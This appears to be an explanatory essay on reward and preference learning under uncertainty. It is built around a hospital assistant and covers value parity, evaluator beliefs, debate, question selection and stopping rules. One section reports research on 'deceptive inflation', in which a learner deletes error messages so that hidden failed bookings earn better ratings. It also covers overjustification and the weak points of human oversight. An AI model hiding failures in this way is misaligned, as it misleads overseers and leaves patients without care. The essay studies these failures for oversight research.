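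Suppose a hospital can afford either a hospice ward or a stroke unit, and a manager who knows all about both judges that neither is better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved hospice, say one with a garden, would be better than the stroke unit, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal prizes makes it the better prize. The manager agrees that the garden improves the hospice but still does not think the improved hospice is better than the stroke unit. If the manager is right, the original hospice and the stroke unit are not equally good, even though neither is better.

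No reward function can represent the manager's view. A reward function that scores the hospice neither higher nor lower than the stroke unit must score them equally, and the garden then breaks the tie. A standard reward learner considers only reward functions, so it rules out the manager's view in advance.

The pattern could show up in data. Suppose managers choose the hospice over the stroke unit 50% of the time, and the hospice with a garden over the plain one 99% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the garden is worth 4.6 points, so 99% should also choose the hospice with a garden over the stroke unit. If the managers still split about evenly, no single reward function fits. But people may find similar options easier to compare than different ones, which would produce the same data even if every option had an exact value.

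The most common objection to the argument is that the manager doesn't know which is better. Someone who can't tell whether the hospice is better than the stroke unit usually still can't tell after a small improvement to one of them. The argument works only if the manager can rightly judge that neither is better, which is a stronger claim than that the manager can't decide. If the objection succeeds, the case belongs under one of the first two readings.

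Some who accept the argument conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang accepts it too, but holds in *Human in the Loop!* that people can compare the options, which stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. They are *on a par*, meaning that they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A career as a physician and a career as an architect may be on a par.

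John Broome argued in 1997 that such cases are better understood as vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, it may be indeterminate whether the hospice is better. If hospices ranging from dreadful to superb are each compared with the same stroke unit, the dreadful ones are worse, the superb ones are better, and there is a zone of hard cases in between.

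Broome argued that if the hospices in this zone were definitely neither better nor worse than the unit, the zone would need sharp edges. He relied on the principle that if it is false that the unit is better than a hospice, but not false that the hospice is better than the unit, then the hospice is better. Near the top of the zone, it is false that the unit is better. If it were vague whether a hospice there is better, then it would not be false that the hospice is better, so by the principle it would be better. Because sharp edges are hard to believe in, Broome preferred to treat the whole zone as vague. The principle is the weak point of his argument, and some philosophers reject it.

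Chang's main reply is that a coin toss is acceptable when a concept is vague, because one may sharpen the concept arbitrarily. In a hard choice, she claims, the relation between the options never makes a coin toss acceptable. The kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues give this only mixed support. People often chose the coin when they could, though some may just have wanted to give both patients a fair chance.

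If Broome is right, each reward function the learner considers may be one acceptable way to make "better" precise, and its probability is not the chance that it is true. If Chang is right, every reward function misdescribes the two options, because each ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal.

### Should machines face hard choices?

Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should recognise hard choices, because people face them all the time and the machines are supposed to share human values. In her view, current designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but not for parity. She wants people to take part when a machine reaches a hard choice.

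This proposal rests on Chang's view, as described in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), that people can resolve hard choices by committing themselves to one option and so creating new reasons for it. On this view, no question asked beforehand could reveal which option is better for someone choosing between medicine and architecture. A learner might still predict the choice, but it would be wrong to treat the choice as evidence of a ranking that already existed.

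Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups. One of their examples is Amazon's face recognition software, which falsely matched some members of the US Congress to arrest photos in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon replied that the testers had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such uses. Dobbe and colleagues argue that more engineering can't settle disputes like this, and propose that people affected by a system should be able to dissent while it is being designed, trained and used. They use parity as a helpful way to think about these disputes, without claiming that it is the correct theory of value.

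Chang draws the contrast between parity and uncertainty too sharply. She says that under uncertainty it is permissible to flip a coin, as if choosing between two black boxes. The hospital assistant example shows why this is often false. At even odds between L and W, the assistant's compromise policy did better than a coin flip between the other two policies, and asking another question might have been better still. Her claim is more plausible when there is nothing left to ask and no better option. A more practical difficulty is that a machine would have to tell parity apart from two nearly equal rewards, or from ignorance, and the hospice example suggests that choice data alone may not be enough.

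Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a different problem for language models. Truths about geography fit together, so a model can infer that San Francisco is west of New York from the fact that New York is east of San Francisco. If two of its claims about geography conflict, at least one is wrong. Queloz argues that values often don't fit together this way. Kindness can require one thing and truthfulness another, with no mistake on either side, so a model can't rely as much on consistency to fill gaps and correct errors.

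The hospital designers may have made the mistake this suggests. Life-years and severity may both matter, in which case L and W are not rival hypotheses. An assistant that gives each a probability of 0.5 would then represent two real values as one unknown value.

But a question can have an answer even when values conflict. Queloz himself stresses that values can be compared without a common unit, and that people can have good reasons to put one first in a particular case. A learner could try to learn those judgements case by case. It would need more data because one case would reveal less about the next, but slow learning does not make the uncertainty irreducible. Utilitarians also reject the starting point, since they hold that all values are ultimately forms of one value.

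### What disagreement can establish by itself

Disagreement can give people a reason to be less sure now. Sarah McGrath argues that a belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and one has no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think oneself mistaken. Designers who accept this should not give the assistant a prior of 0.99 for L if equally careful colleagues favour W. Other philosophers think that one may hold firm despite such disagreement. But Tersman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even on McGrath's view, the parties might still acquire the knowledge they now lack.

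Lasting disagreement doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty is irreducible, because it is compatible with all four readings. Other evidence could help to distinguish them. If the staff come to agree after studying the same survival data, or once the decision no longer affects their own departments, some of them were probably mistaken for ordinary reasons. If they know the same facts, have nothing to gain, and still divide according to how they grew up, relativism becomes more plausible. If small improvements to an option don't change their choices, that is some evidence for parity or vagueness. It is hard to think of comparable evidence for a fact that nobody can discover, because such a fact wouldn't affect anything the assistant could observe.

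## What can be learned about situations people cannot evaluate?

So far, the hospital's staff have understood the cases they were judging. They knew which patient was sicker and which would gain more years. But people may also have to judge outcomes that they can't see, can't understand or have never thought about. Such judgments can face four obstacles, which need different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | Would more answers of the same kind help? | What else could help? |
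|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator does not see what happened | A program deletes an error message | Only up to a limit | Revealing or describing the hidden outcome, or knowing what the evaluator believes |
| The evaluator sees it but cannot follow it | A nurse judges a highly technical treatment plan | Yes, if answers beat chance and people make different mistakes | Assistance, if it does not just lead people to copy the assistant |
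| The evaluator has no settled preference | Some patients could live a thousand years | No, they only measure reactions to a particular wording | Reflection, if different ways of reflecting lead to the same answer |
| The experience would change the evaluator | Living for a thousand years | They show what people want before and after | Nothing, until someone decides whose judgment counts |

### Outcomes that evaluators do not see

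Suppose the assistant also books scans, and staff rate its work by reading a log. A failed booking produces an error message unless the assistant deletes it. A clean log can therefore mean either a successful booking or a hidden failure. A successful booking is worth 10. A visible failure is worth 0, because a nurse can rebook by phone. A hidden failure is worth −10, because nobody knows that the patient has no scan.

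Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of feedback. In their model, people rate what they see by the value they expect it to have:

rating(o) = Σ B(x | o) G(x)

Here o is the observation, G(x) is the value of outcome x, and B(x | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to x after seeing o. The sum runs over all outcomes. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to the ratings instead of the true values. If staff who see a clean log are 90% sure that the booking succeeded, their rating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

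A standard reward learner assumes that people see everything, so it gives a value of 8 to both outcomes that produce a clean log. After a failed booking, it will delete the message, since 8 is better than 0. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a policy that gets better ratings while making people overestimate the results more.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If staff who see a clean log think success is only 30% likely, they rate it −4. The assistant may then learn to send a long confirmation of every booking, even if reading it reduces the value of a success from 10 to 6. This is *overjustification*: the policy gives up value so that people will not underestimate it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the outcome fully determines what people see, a policy that gets the best ratings without being truly best must show at least one of these faults when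 compared with a truly best policy that gets lower ratings.

One might hope to fix this by telling the learner what people believe. The *belief matrix* lists those beliefs:

| What staff see | Successful booking | Hidden failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error message | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let g be the value of a successful booking and h the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure as the zero point. Unlimited comparisons of logs then reveal only that

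0.9g + 0.1h = 8

The true values, g = 10 and h = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do the pairs g = 8, h = 8 and g = 0, h = 80. Adding any number t to g and subtracting 9t from h leaves every rating unchanged. Under the true values the assistant should never hide a failure, but under the other two pairs it should hide every one. The remaining uncertainty therefore affects what the assistant should do, and it is irreducible as long as the learner gets only ratings of logs.

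The general theorem says that the ratings determine G up to a constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first set, the *kernel* of the belief matrix, contains every change in values that leaves all ratings the same. The second contains the value functions produced by adding up rewards over the situations in a sequence of events. The overlap of the two sets is the *ambiguity*. It depends on people's beliefs and on the environment, but not on the true values or the number of comparisons. Unlike potential shaping, a change within the ambiguity can alter which policy is best.

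### What can remove the ambiguity

The learner can find out how bad a hidden failure is even if the staff never see one. Suppose during a network outage, staff who see a clean log think success is only 50% likely and rate the log 0. This gives a second equation, 0.5g + 0.5h = 0, so h = −g. Substituting into the first equation gives 0.8g = 8, so g = 10 and h = −10.

The designers could also describe a hidden failure and ask how bad it would be, or pay someone to check what really happened in a sample of cases. Both methods reveal h without relying on beliefs about logs, although the first works only for failures the designers have thought of. Sometimes the environment alone removes the ambiguity. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a program installs software and the log shows nothing after a success. No ambiguity remains in that case because the value of a sequence must be the sum of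 the rewards for its steps.

The calculation with the outage works only if the learner knows the staff's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred values, but the inferred values are more sensitive to these errors when the beliefs are more alike. If the learner thinks the staff's belief during an outage is 0.51 instead of 0.50, it infers −10.5 for a hidden failure, which is close to the truth. If the true belief during an outage were 0.88, close to the usual 0.90, and the learner thought it was 0.89, it would infer −28.

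In four simulated tests involving software installation, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In theory, some ambiguity should have remained in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The evaluator's beliefs were known exactly because it was simulated, but real people do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events.

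*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of *features*, the general properties that people care about. In one example, the features of a piece of code are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, no rating depends on how bad vulnerabilities are, and one value function that fits all the ratings even rewards vulnerabilities.

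Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. The evaluator still misses the other vulnerability, but the learner accounts for this by treating that rating as a judgment of code that seemed safe. The general condition is that the combinations of features people believe they see must span all the combinations that can really occur, meaning that each real combination is a weighted sum of believed ones, with positive or negative weights.

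Designers will rarely know which features people use. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of beliefs is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a capable AI model, prompted to interpret what it sees the way a typical human evaluator would. They call this step speculative and have not tested it. A prompt might make a model imitate human answers without changing what it represents internally.

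### Helping people judge what they cannot follow

The evaluator in the code example saw everything and still missed a vulnerability. Designers can try to prevent such mistakes by helping people evaluate, instead of modelling the mistakes.

Even a small gain in accuracy can help a learner, because combining many answers that are only slightly better than chance gives a more accurate one if people make their mistakes independently.

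One proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people, using questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the risks of "mirror life". The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view. Each debater made three short arguments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

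Debate helped people correct mistakes, but their accuracy of 57.6% is not far above chance. At that accuracy, a learner would need about 180 independent answers to reach odds of 4,096 to 1, compared with ten answers to the hospital's discriminating question. Combining judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can mislead a judge with true evidence by choosing how to frame it.

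A simpler method is to have an AI critic check a proposed answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges instead of people. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of simply accepting them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. These tasks have answers that a program can verify, so the results may not carry over to questions about values.

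Designers can also split a hard question into easier ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model do this and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for long reading passages and 10 points for fact-finding. It did not rise for detecting deception. There, the model's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

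A larger study by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, shows a danger in such help. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety questions. They compared unaided groups of three with groups who saw an AI model's top three answers and groups who worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model showing its answers was wrong, without and with help |
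|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – |
| Top three answers | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Human answers are therefore less informative to a learner that already knows the model's answer. If every question had two options, a person's agreement would multiply the odds that the model was right by 1.20 without the top three answers and by only 1.05 with them. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that the help caused the difference.

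What an AI assistant shows people seems to affect how much it helps them judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind in which an AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combination was right 89.3% of the time when people worked unaided, and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit of the search results disappeared as people gained practice.

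### Experts without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the help worked. With questions of value, they often can't tell. Splitting a question into parts may not solve this problem, because some parts may still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

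*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree on such a task. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

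Answers may be informative even when agreement is low. If each comparison had a right answer and each researcher independently found it with probability 0.62, two of them would agree 53% of the time. But researchers with different priorities could also agree that often.

After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. Across all judgments, it was 49%, slightly lower than before. Much of the improvement therefore came from selecting clearer comparisons, which did not reduce the uncertainty about the others. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement on those is 77%.

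Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed:

| Cause | Share | Could more information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or an ambiguous task | 28% | Yes, with clearer text and more time |
| Not knowing about earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Often, by running the experiment |
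| Different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% | Perhaps not |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

At least a third of the disagreement therefore looks reducible. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so more time might have removed some of the disagreement. Even the different weights may not be permanent, since people can change their priorities when they hear a good argument.

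### Patients who could live a thousand years

Suppose a new treatment lets some patients live for a thousand years. Patient A is ageing but otherwise well, and would gain 900 years. Patient B will die this week without treatment, but has another illness and would gain only 30 years. Hypothesis L (save the most life-years) favours A, and hypothesis W (treat the worst-off first) favours B.

In the past, the staff have consistently favoured life-years, but no patient could gain more than 50 years. The assistant is therefore almost certain of L and chooses A. A third hypothesis is that the staff follow L for gains of up to 50 years and W for larger ones. It predicts the same past answers as L, so, as with healthy life-years, those answers can't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. The assistant is confident about A because its designers chose to leave the third hypothesis out.

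Asking the staff would settle the matter quickly if they already have a view about such patients, but they may not have one. For example, 70% might choose A when the question mentions 900 extra years, and 30% when it mentions letting someone die this week. More answers would make both percentages more precise without showing which wording reveals what the staff want.

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the argument about planners and rewards with Mindermann, claims that human values are *underdefined* in such cases. His 2019 research agenda on synthesising human preferences treats preferences as partial judgments that people make within their mental models of particular situations. These judgments can conflict, and they may not cover very unfamiliar cases. On this view, someone has to choose how to extend the staff's values, because there is no missing fact about what they want for the learner to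 find. Several ways of extending them may be reasonable.

A common reply is that idealised reflection would fill the gaps. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If that is right, there can be a fact about what the staff value even if none of them has a preference yet. The learner could gather evidence about it by giving people information, time and good arguments, and observing how their opinions change.

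The reply works only if a person's reflection would end in the same values whatever path it took. Philosophers' answers about the runaway trolley changed with the order of the questions, and the order of arguments might similarly affect where a long reflection ends. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may give different results, so someone must still choose between them. A person might also reject now what they would come to value after a thousand small changes of mind.

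Armstrong is right that having no settled preference is different from having an unknown one, but a question on which people have no settled preference may still have an answer. If groups of staff who reflected in different ways all came to favour patient B, it would make sense to treat this as a discovery about their values. If each way of reflecting led to a different conclusion, more reflection would not help until someone chose which way to use. Nobody knows which would happen for questions this unfamiliar.

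### Experiences that change the judge

Asking the patients themselves may not settle whether a thousand years of life is worth having. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be settled this way. An experience can be *epistemically* transformative, so that a person can't know what it is like without having it, and *personally* transformative, so that it changes what the person cares about. Her examples include having a first child and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Even if every vampire says that it is wonderful, their answers may reflect values they acquired by becoming vampires.

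Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by estimating how much they would value each outcome. Elizabeth Harman replies that they can often rely on what others report. A learner could do so too. If most people who have lived for centuries are glad they did, a new patient probably will be too. Paul doubts that a particular person can learn enough from such averages, because people respond differently. That uncertainty is at least partly reducible, since a learner could study people who resemble the patient.

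It is harder to decide which judgment counts. Suppose that before treatment a patient gives a very long life a value of 2 and an ordinary one 8, and that after treatment the same patient would give them 9 and 1. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. With a weight w on the later values and 1 − w on the earlier ones, treatment is better if

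2(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + w

which means that w must be above 0.43. Enough data about similar patients could determine all four values, but not w. The patient might have a view about w, but treatment could change that view as well.

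## Which questions should the learner ask, and when should it stop?

Asking the right questions would reduce much of the hospital assistant's uncertainty, although people may never settle whether a thousand years of life is worth having. The staff have patients to see, so the assistant can't ask everything. It needs a way to rank questions and a rule for when to stop.

### Expected information gain

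The usual method ranks questions by how much the learner expects the answer to teach it. This *expected information gain* is the epistemic part of its uncertainty about the answer, meaning the total entropy minus the aleatoric part:

gain(Q) = H(answer) − Σ P(h) H(answer | h)

The sum runs over the value hypotheses h. For the assistant's three questions, in bits:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the hypothesis were known | Expected gain |
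|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating, when L has probability 0.5 | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Discriminating, when L has probability 0.9 | 0.827 | 0.722 | 0.105 |
| Agreeing | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Toss-up | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second term is easy to forget, but leaving it out is a serious mistake, because the learner would then choose whichever question has the least predictable answer. Once L has a probability of 0.9, the assistant expects the answer A to a discriminating question 74% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.827 bits. The toss-up question has an entropy of 1 bit, so the learner would prefer it and could go on asking about identical patients forever.

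*Volume removal*, a popular method in robotics, had this flaw. It selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the space of hypotheses, which amounts to maximising 1 − Σ P(answer)². When L has a probability of 0.9, the toss-up question scores 0.5 and the discriminating question only 0.38. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the optimisation software tended to get stuck on a lower-scoring question.

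Even those other questions were often hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether someone preferred 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues switched to information gain, which takes no more computing and favours questions that people can answer confidently whatever their values are. In their user studies, with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm, participants found the new questions easier. They also preferred the behaviour that the simulated robots learned from those questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for preference learning.

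### Where information gain misleads

A learner calculates information gain from its own beliefs, so it won't ask about something it is wrongly sure of. This can easily happen when a robot learns from demonstrations first and asks questions later. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proved that this order is the most informative under its assumptions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding the laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot may conclude that distance from people doesn't matter, and then waste its first questions undoing that conclusion.

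Merker and colleagues sort the features of a task into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well. It discards what it learned about features the person neglected, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it focuses on those features. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have a weight near zero. In simulations, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot can also tell people which neglected features to focus on, which improved learning further in a user study.

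The method assumes that a language model can correctly judge which features are irrelevant. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot will rarely ask about it. The method also assumes that when the robot tells people what to focus on, they ignore everything else, which they may not do.

Information gain can also lead a learner to ask questions that have little to do with its work. The assistant's hypotheses might disagree most about patients who could live a thousand years, because no past answer bears on such cases. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of a robot that learns from people's preferences. The robot needed about 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule that concentrated on pairs near an unresolved boundary between "better" and "worse" to reduce its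 prediction error to 10%.

One remedy is to count only information about the quantity that the decision depends on. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) does this for medical treatments with several outcomes. Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes from real patients. The learner picks the comparison that should reveal the most about the treatment's effect on a chosen kind of patient, where the effect is judged by the clinicians' preferences.

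Researchers also disagree about whether near-ties make good questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that they do, because people's choices are most ambiguous when the options have similar rewards. The toss-up example involves a different kind of tie, because those patients are identical and every hypothesis gives them equal rewards. Suppose the assistant has already learned that the staff care about both severity and life-years, and now has to measure how many years a given difference in severity is worth. It should ask them to choose between a much sicker patient and one whose extra years nearly make up for the difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information an answer gives about a difference in reward is proportional to P(A) × (1 − P(A)), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.09 when people pick A 90% of the time. Near-ties are therefore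 best for measuring a quantity precisely, but easy questions work best when the assistant has to choose between a few very different hypotheses.

### Designing situations in which hypotheses come apart

A learner can also invent the situations it asks about. For example, to tell L from H (save the most *healthy* life-years), the assistant could describe one patient who would live 20 more years in poor health and another who would live 12 more in good health.

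Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this step for robots:

1. The learner draws a varied sample of reward functions from its posterior.
2. For each one, it works out what the robot should do if that reward function were the true one.
3. It finds the pair of behaviours whose comparison has the highest information gain.
4. It changes the environment and repeats the process, searching for the environment that gives the most informative pair.

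In a delivery task, for example, the software changes which streets have grass, asphalt or paving so that a robot that avoids asphalt takes a different route from one that only minimizes distance.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks with ten simulated users each. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.91 to 0.998. A comparison method confined to one environment levelled off at about 0.6 and ran out of informative questions after about eight. In a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for moving a cup across a table and 0.78 for delivery. The better of two alternatives had medians of 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with the new method.

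This is a practical version of the experiments that Amin and Singh proposed, and it needs no control over the real world because people judge imaginary scenes. But it works only as well as people can judge those scenes, and it can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same choices in every environment, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's hypotheses that a person is rational or anti-rational.

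### What an answer is worth

Bits don't measure how much an answer improves a decision. The *value of information* does. It is the payoff that the learner expects if it hears the answer before acting, minus the payoff it expects if it acts now:

VoI(Q) = Σ P(answer) V(beliefs after the answer) − V(beliefs now)

Here V is the expected payoff of the best policy under the assistant's beliefs. Policies l and w each score 10 if the matching hypothesis, L or W, is true and 0 if not, and the compromise scores 7 either way. At even odds the assistant picks the compromise, so V is 7. A discriminating answer raises the probability of L or of W to 0.8, so the matching policy's expected payoff is 8 and the question is worth 1 point. A toss-up question is worth nothing because the assistant will choose the same policy whatever the answer.

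When L has a probability of 0.9, policy l is worth 9. A discriminating question gets answer A with probability 0.74, which raises the value of l to 9.73. It gets answer B with probability 0.26, which lowers the probability of L to 0.69 and makes the compromise the best policy, with a value of 7. The average is 0.74 × 9.73 + 0.26 × 7 = 9.02, so the question is worth 0.02 points. The expected information gain is about 60% lower than at even odds, while the question's value is 98% lower.

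If staff time is counted in points, the assistant can ask whenever its best question is worth more points than the time it takes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to language models that guess animals, diagnose illnesses, recommend flights and shop online. The language model estimates the probabilities the rule needs. The paper compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model reached a chosen level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also led the models to keep asking for longer when a correct answer was worth 10 points (a diagnosis) than when it was worth 1 (an animal), although the penalty per question was the same.

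The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, asking nothing scored 0 and the rule scored −0.96, so the penalties outweighed the benefit of asking. This may be because the model's probabilities for diagnoses were poorly calibrated.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, ranking questions by information gain or asking until entropy was low enough took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information method, for answers of similar quality. Because a correction also provides information, the value-of-information method often answered first and waited for the correction when a simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer.

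### Rules for stopping

The table below applies five stopping rules to the assistant, which starts from even odds. In the first column of results, the assistant may ask questions whose answers help distinguish L from W. In the other two, the ethics board has banned those questions, and answers to the remaining ones don't help.

| Stop when | Average number of questions, no ban | Ban, where L and W favour different patients | Ban, where L and W favour the same patient |
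|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has asked 10 questions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L or W has a probability of at least 0.99 | 6.6 | Never stops | Never stops |
| The best question gains less than 0.05 bits | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The expected regret is at most 1 point | 2.9 | Never stops | 0 |
| The best question is worth less than 0.2 points | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget of questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on human preferences, treats a limited budget as normal, so designers must choose which comparisons to collect and whom to ask. But a fixed budget doesn't depend on what the learner has found out. A learner with a budget of ten questions will ask all ten, even if three would have been enough or none can help.

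A learner that stops at a posterior threshold asks more or fewer questions depending on the answers, but it never reaches the threshold if its uncertainty is irreducible. It can also reach the threshold by mistake, as the assistant did when a question had no right answer and staff answered as if tossing a coin.

Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when the cost of every question exceeds its information gain, and present a proof that this is optimal. However, the proof compares stopping now only with fixed lists of further questions, and a learner can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose L has a probability of 0.9 and each question costs 0.11 bits. A discriminating question gains 0.105 bits, so the rule tells the assistant to stop. But if it asks and hears B, which has a probability of 0.26, the next question gains 0.239 bits. Asking once, and a second time only after a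 B, has an expected net gain of

0.105 − 0.11 + 0.26 × (0.239 − 0.11) ≈ 0.03 bits

so stopping was not optimal. The rule also needs a price in bits, and nothing in the payoff table shows how many bits a nurse's time is worth.

A regret threshold uses the payoffs instead. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a robot that puts groceries in a fridge the way its owner likes. A language model suggests several preferences that fit the owner's demonstrations, and a plan for each. The robot chooses questions by information gain, but stops as soon as some plan has a low enough expected regret:

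Σ P(h) × [payoff of the best plan under h − payoff of this plan under h] ≤ ε

In 100 simulated tests, it asked 2.15 questions on average, fewer than the other methods that asked questions. It found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, more often than any of those methods. The rule lets the robot stop asking while several preferences are still possible, if one plan suits them all. In the hospital, the assistant would stop at once when L and W favour the same patient. When they favour different patients and the ban applies, it would never stop, because its expected regret stays at 3 points.

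Any rule that might never stop needs a cap, and a learner that reaches the cap should report that it did. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, recommend a capped rule for software that helps someone pick the best of n options by comparing two at a time. The software collects n comparisons, then continues until there is at most a 10% probability that its recommendation is more than 5% worse than the best option, or until it has asked 2n more questions. It reports the recommendation, an upper bound on that probability, and the reason it stopped.

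In simulations with 11 or 15 options, only 28% to 70% of runs met the stopping criterion, depending on how noisy the answers were, and the others hit the cap. Among the runs that met the criterion, at most 9.5% ended with a loss above 5%, in line with the 10% target. A user who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether it came with that assurance. The assurance also depends on the model's assumption about noise. Under a more optimistic assumption, the figure rose to about 17% when answers were very noisy.

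### The danger of looking only one question ahead

Most of these rules consider one question at a time. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) calls this approach *myopic* and explains that analysts use it because computing the value of every possible sequence of questions is intractable. A myopic rule can make reducible uncertainty look irreducible.

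Suppose the staff are less consistent, so that they pick A with probability 0.6 if L is true and 0.4 if W is true. Starting from even odds, one answer raises the probability of L or W to 0.6, and two matching answers raise it to 0.69. The assistant switches from the compromise only above 0.7, so one or two questions can't change what it does. Three matching answers raise the probability to 0.77, which makes the matching policy worth 7.71, or 0.71 more than the compromise. All three answers match 28% of the time, so asking three questions is worth 0.28 × 0.71 ≈ 0.2 points.

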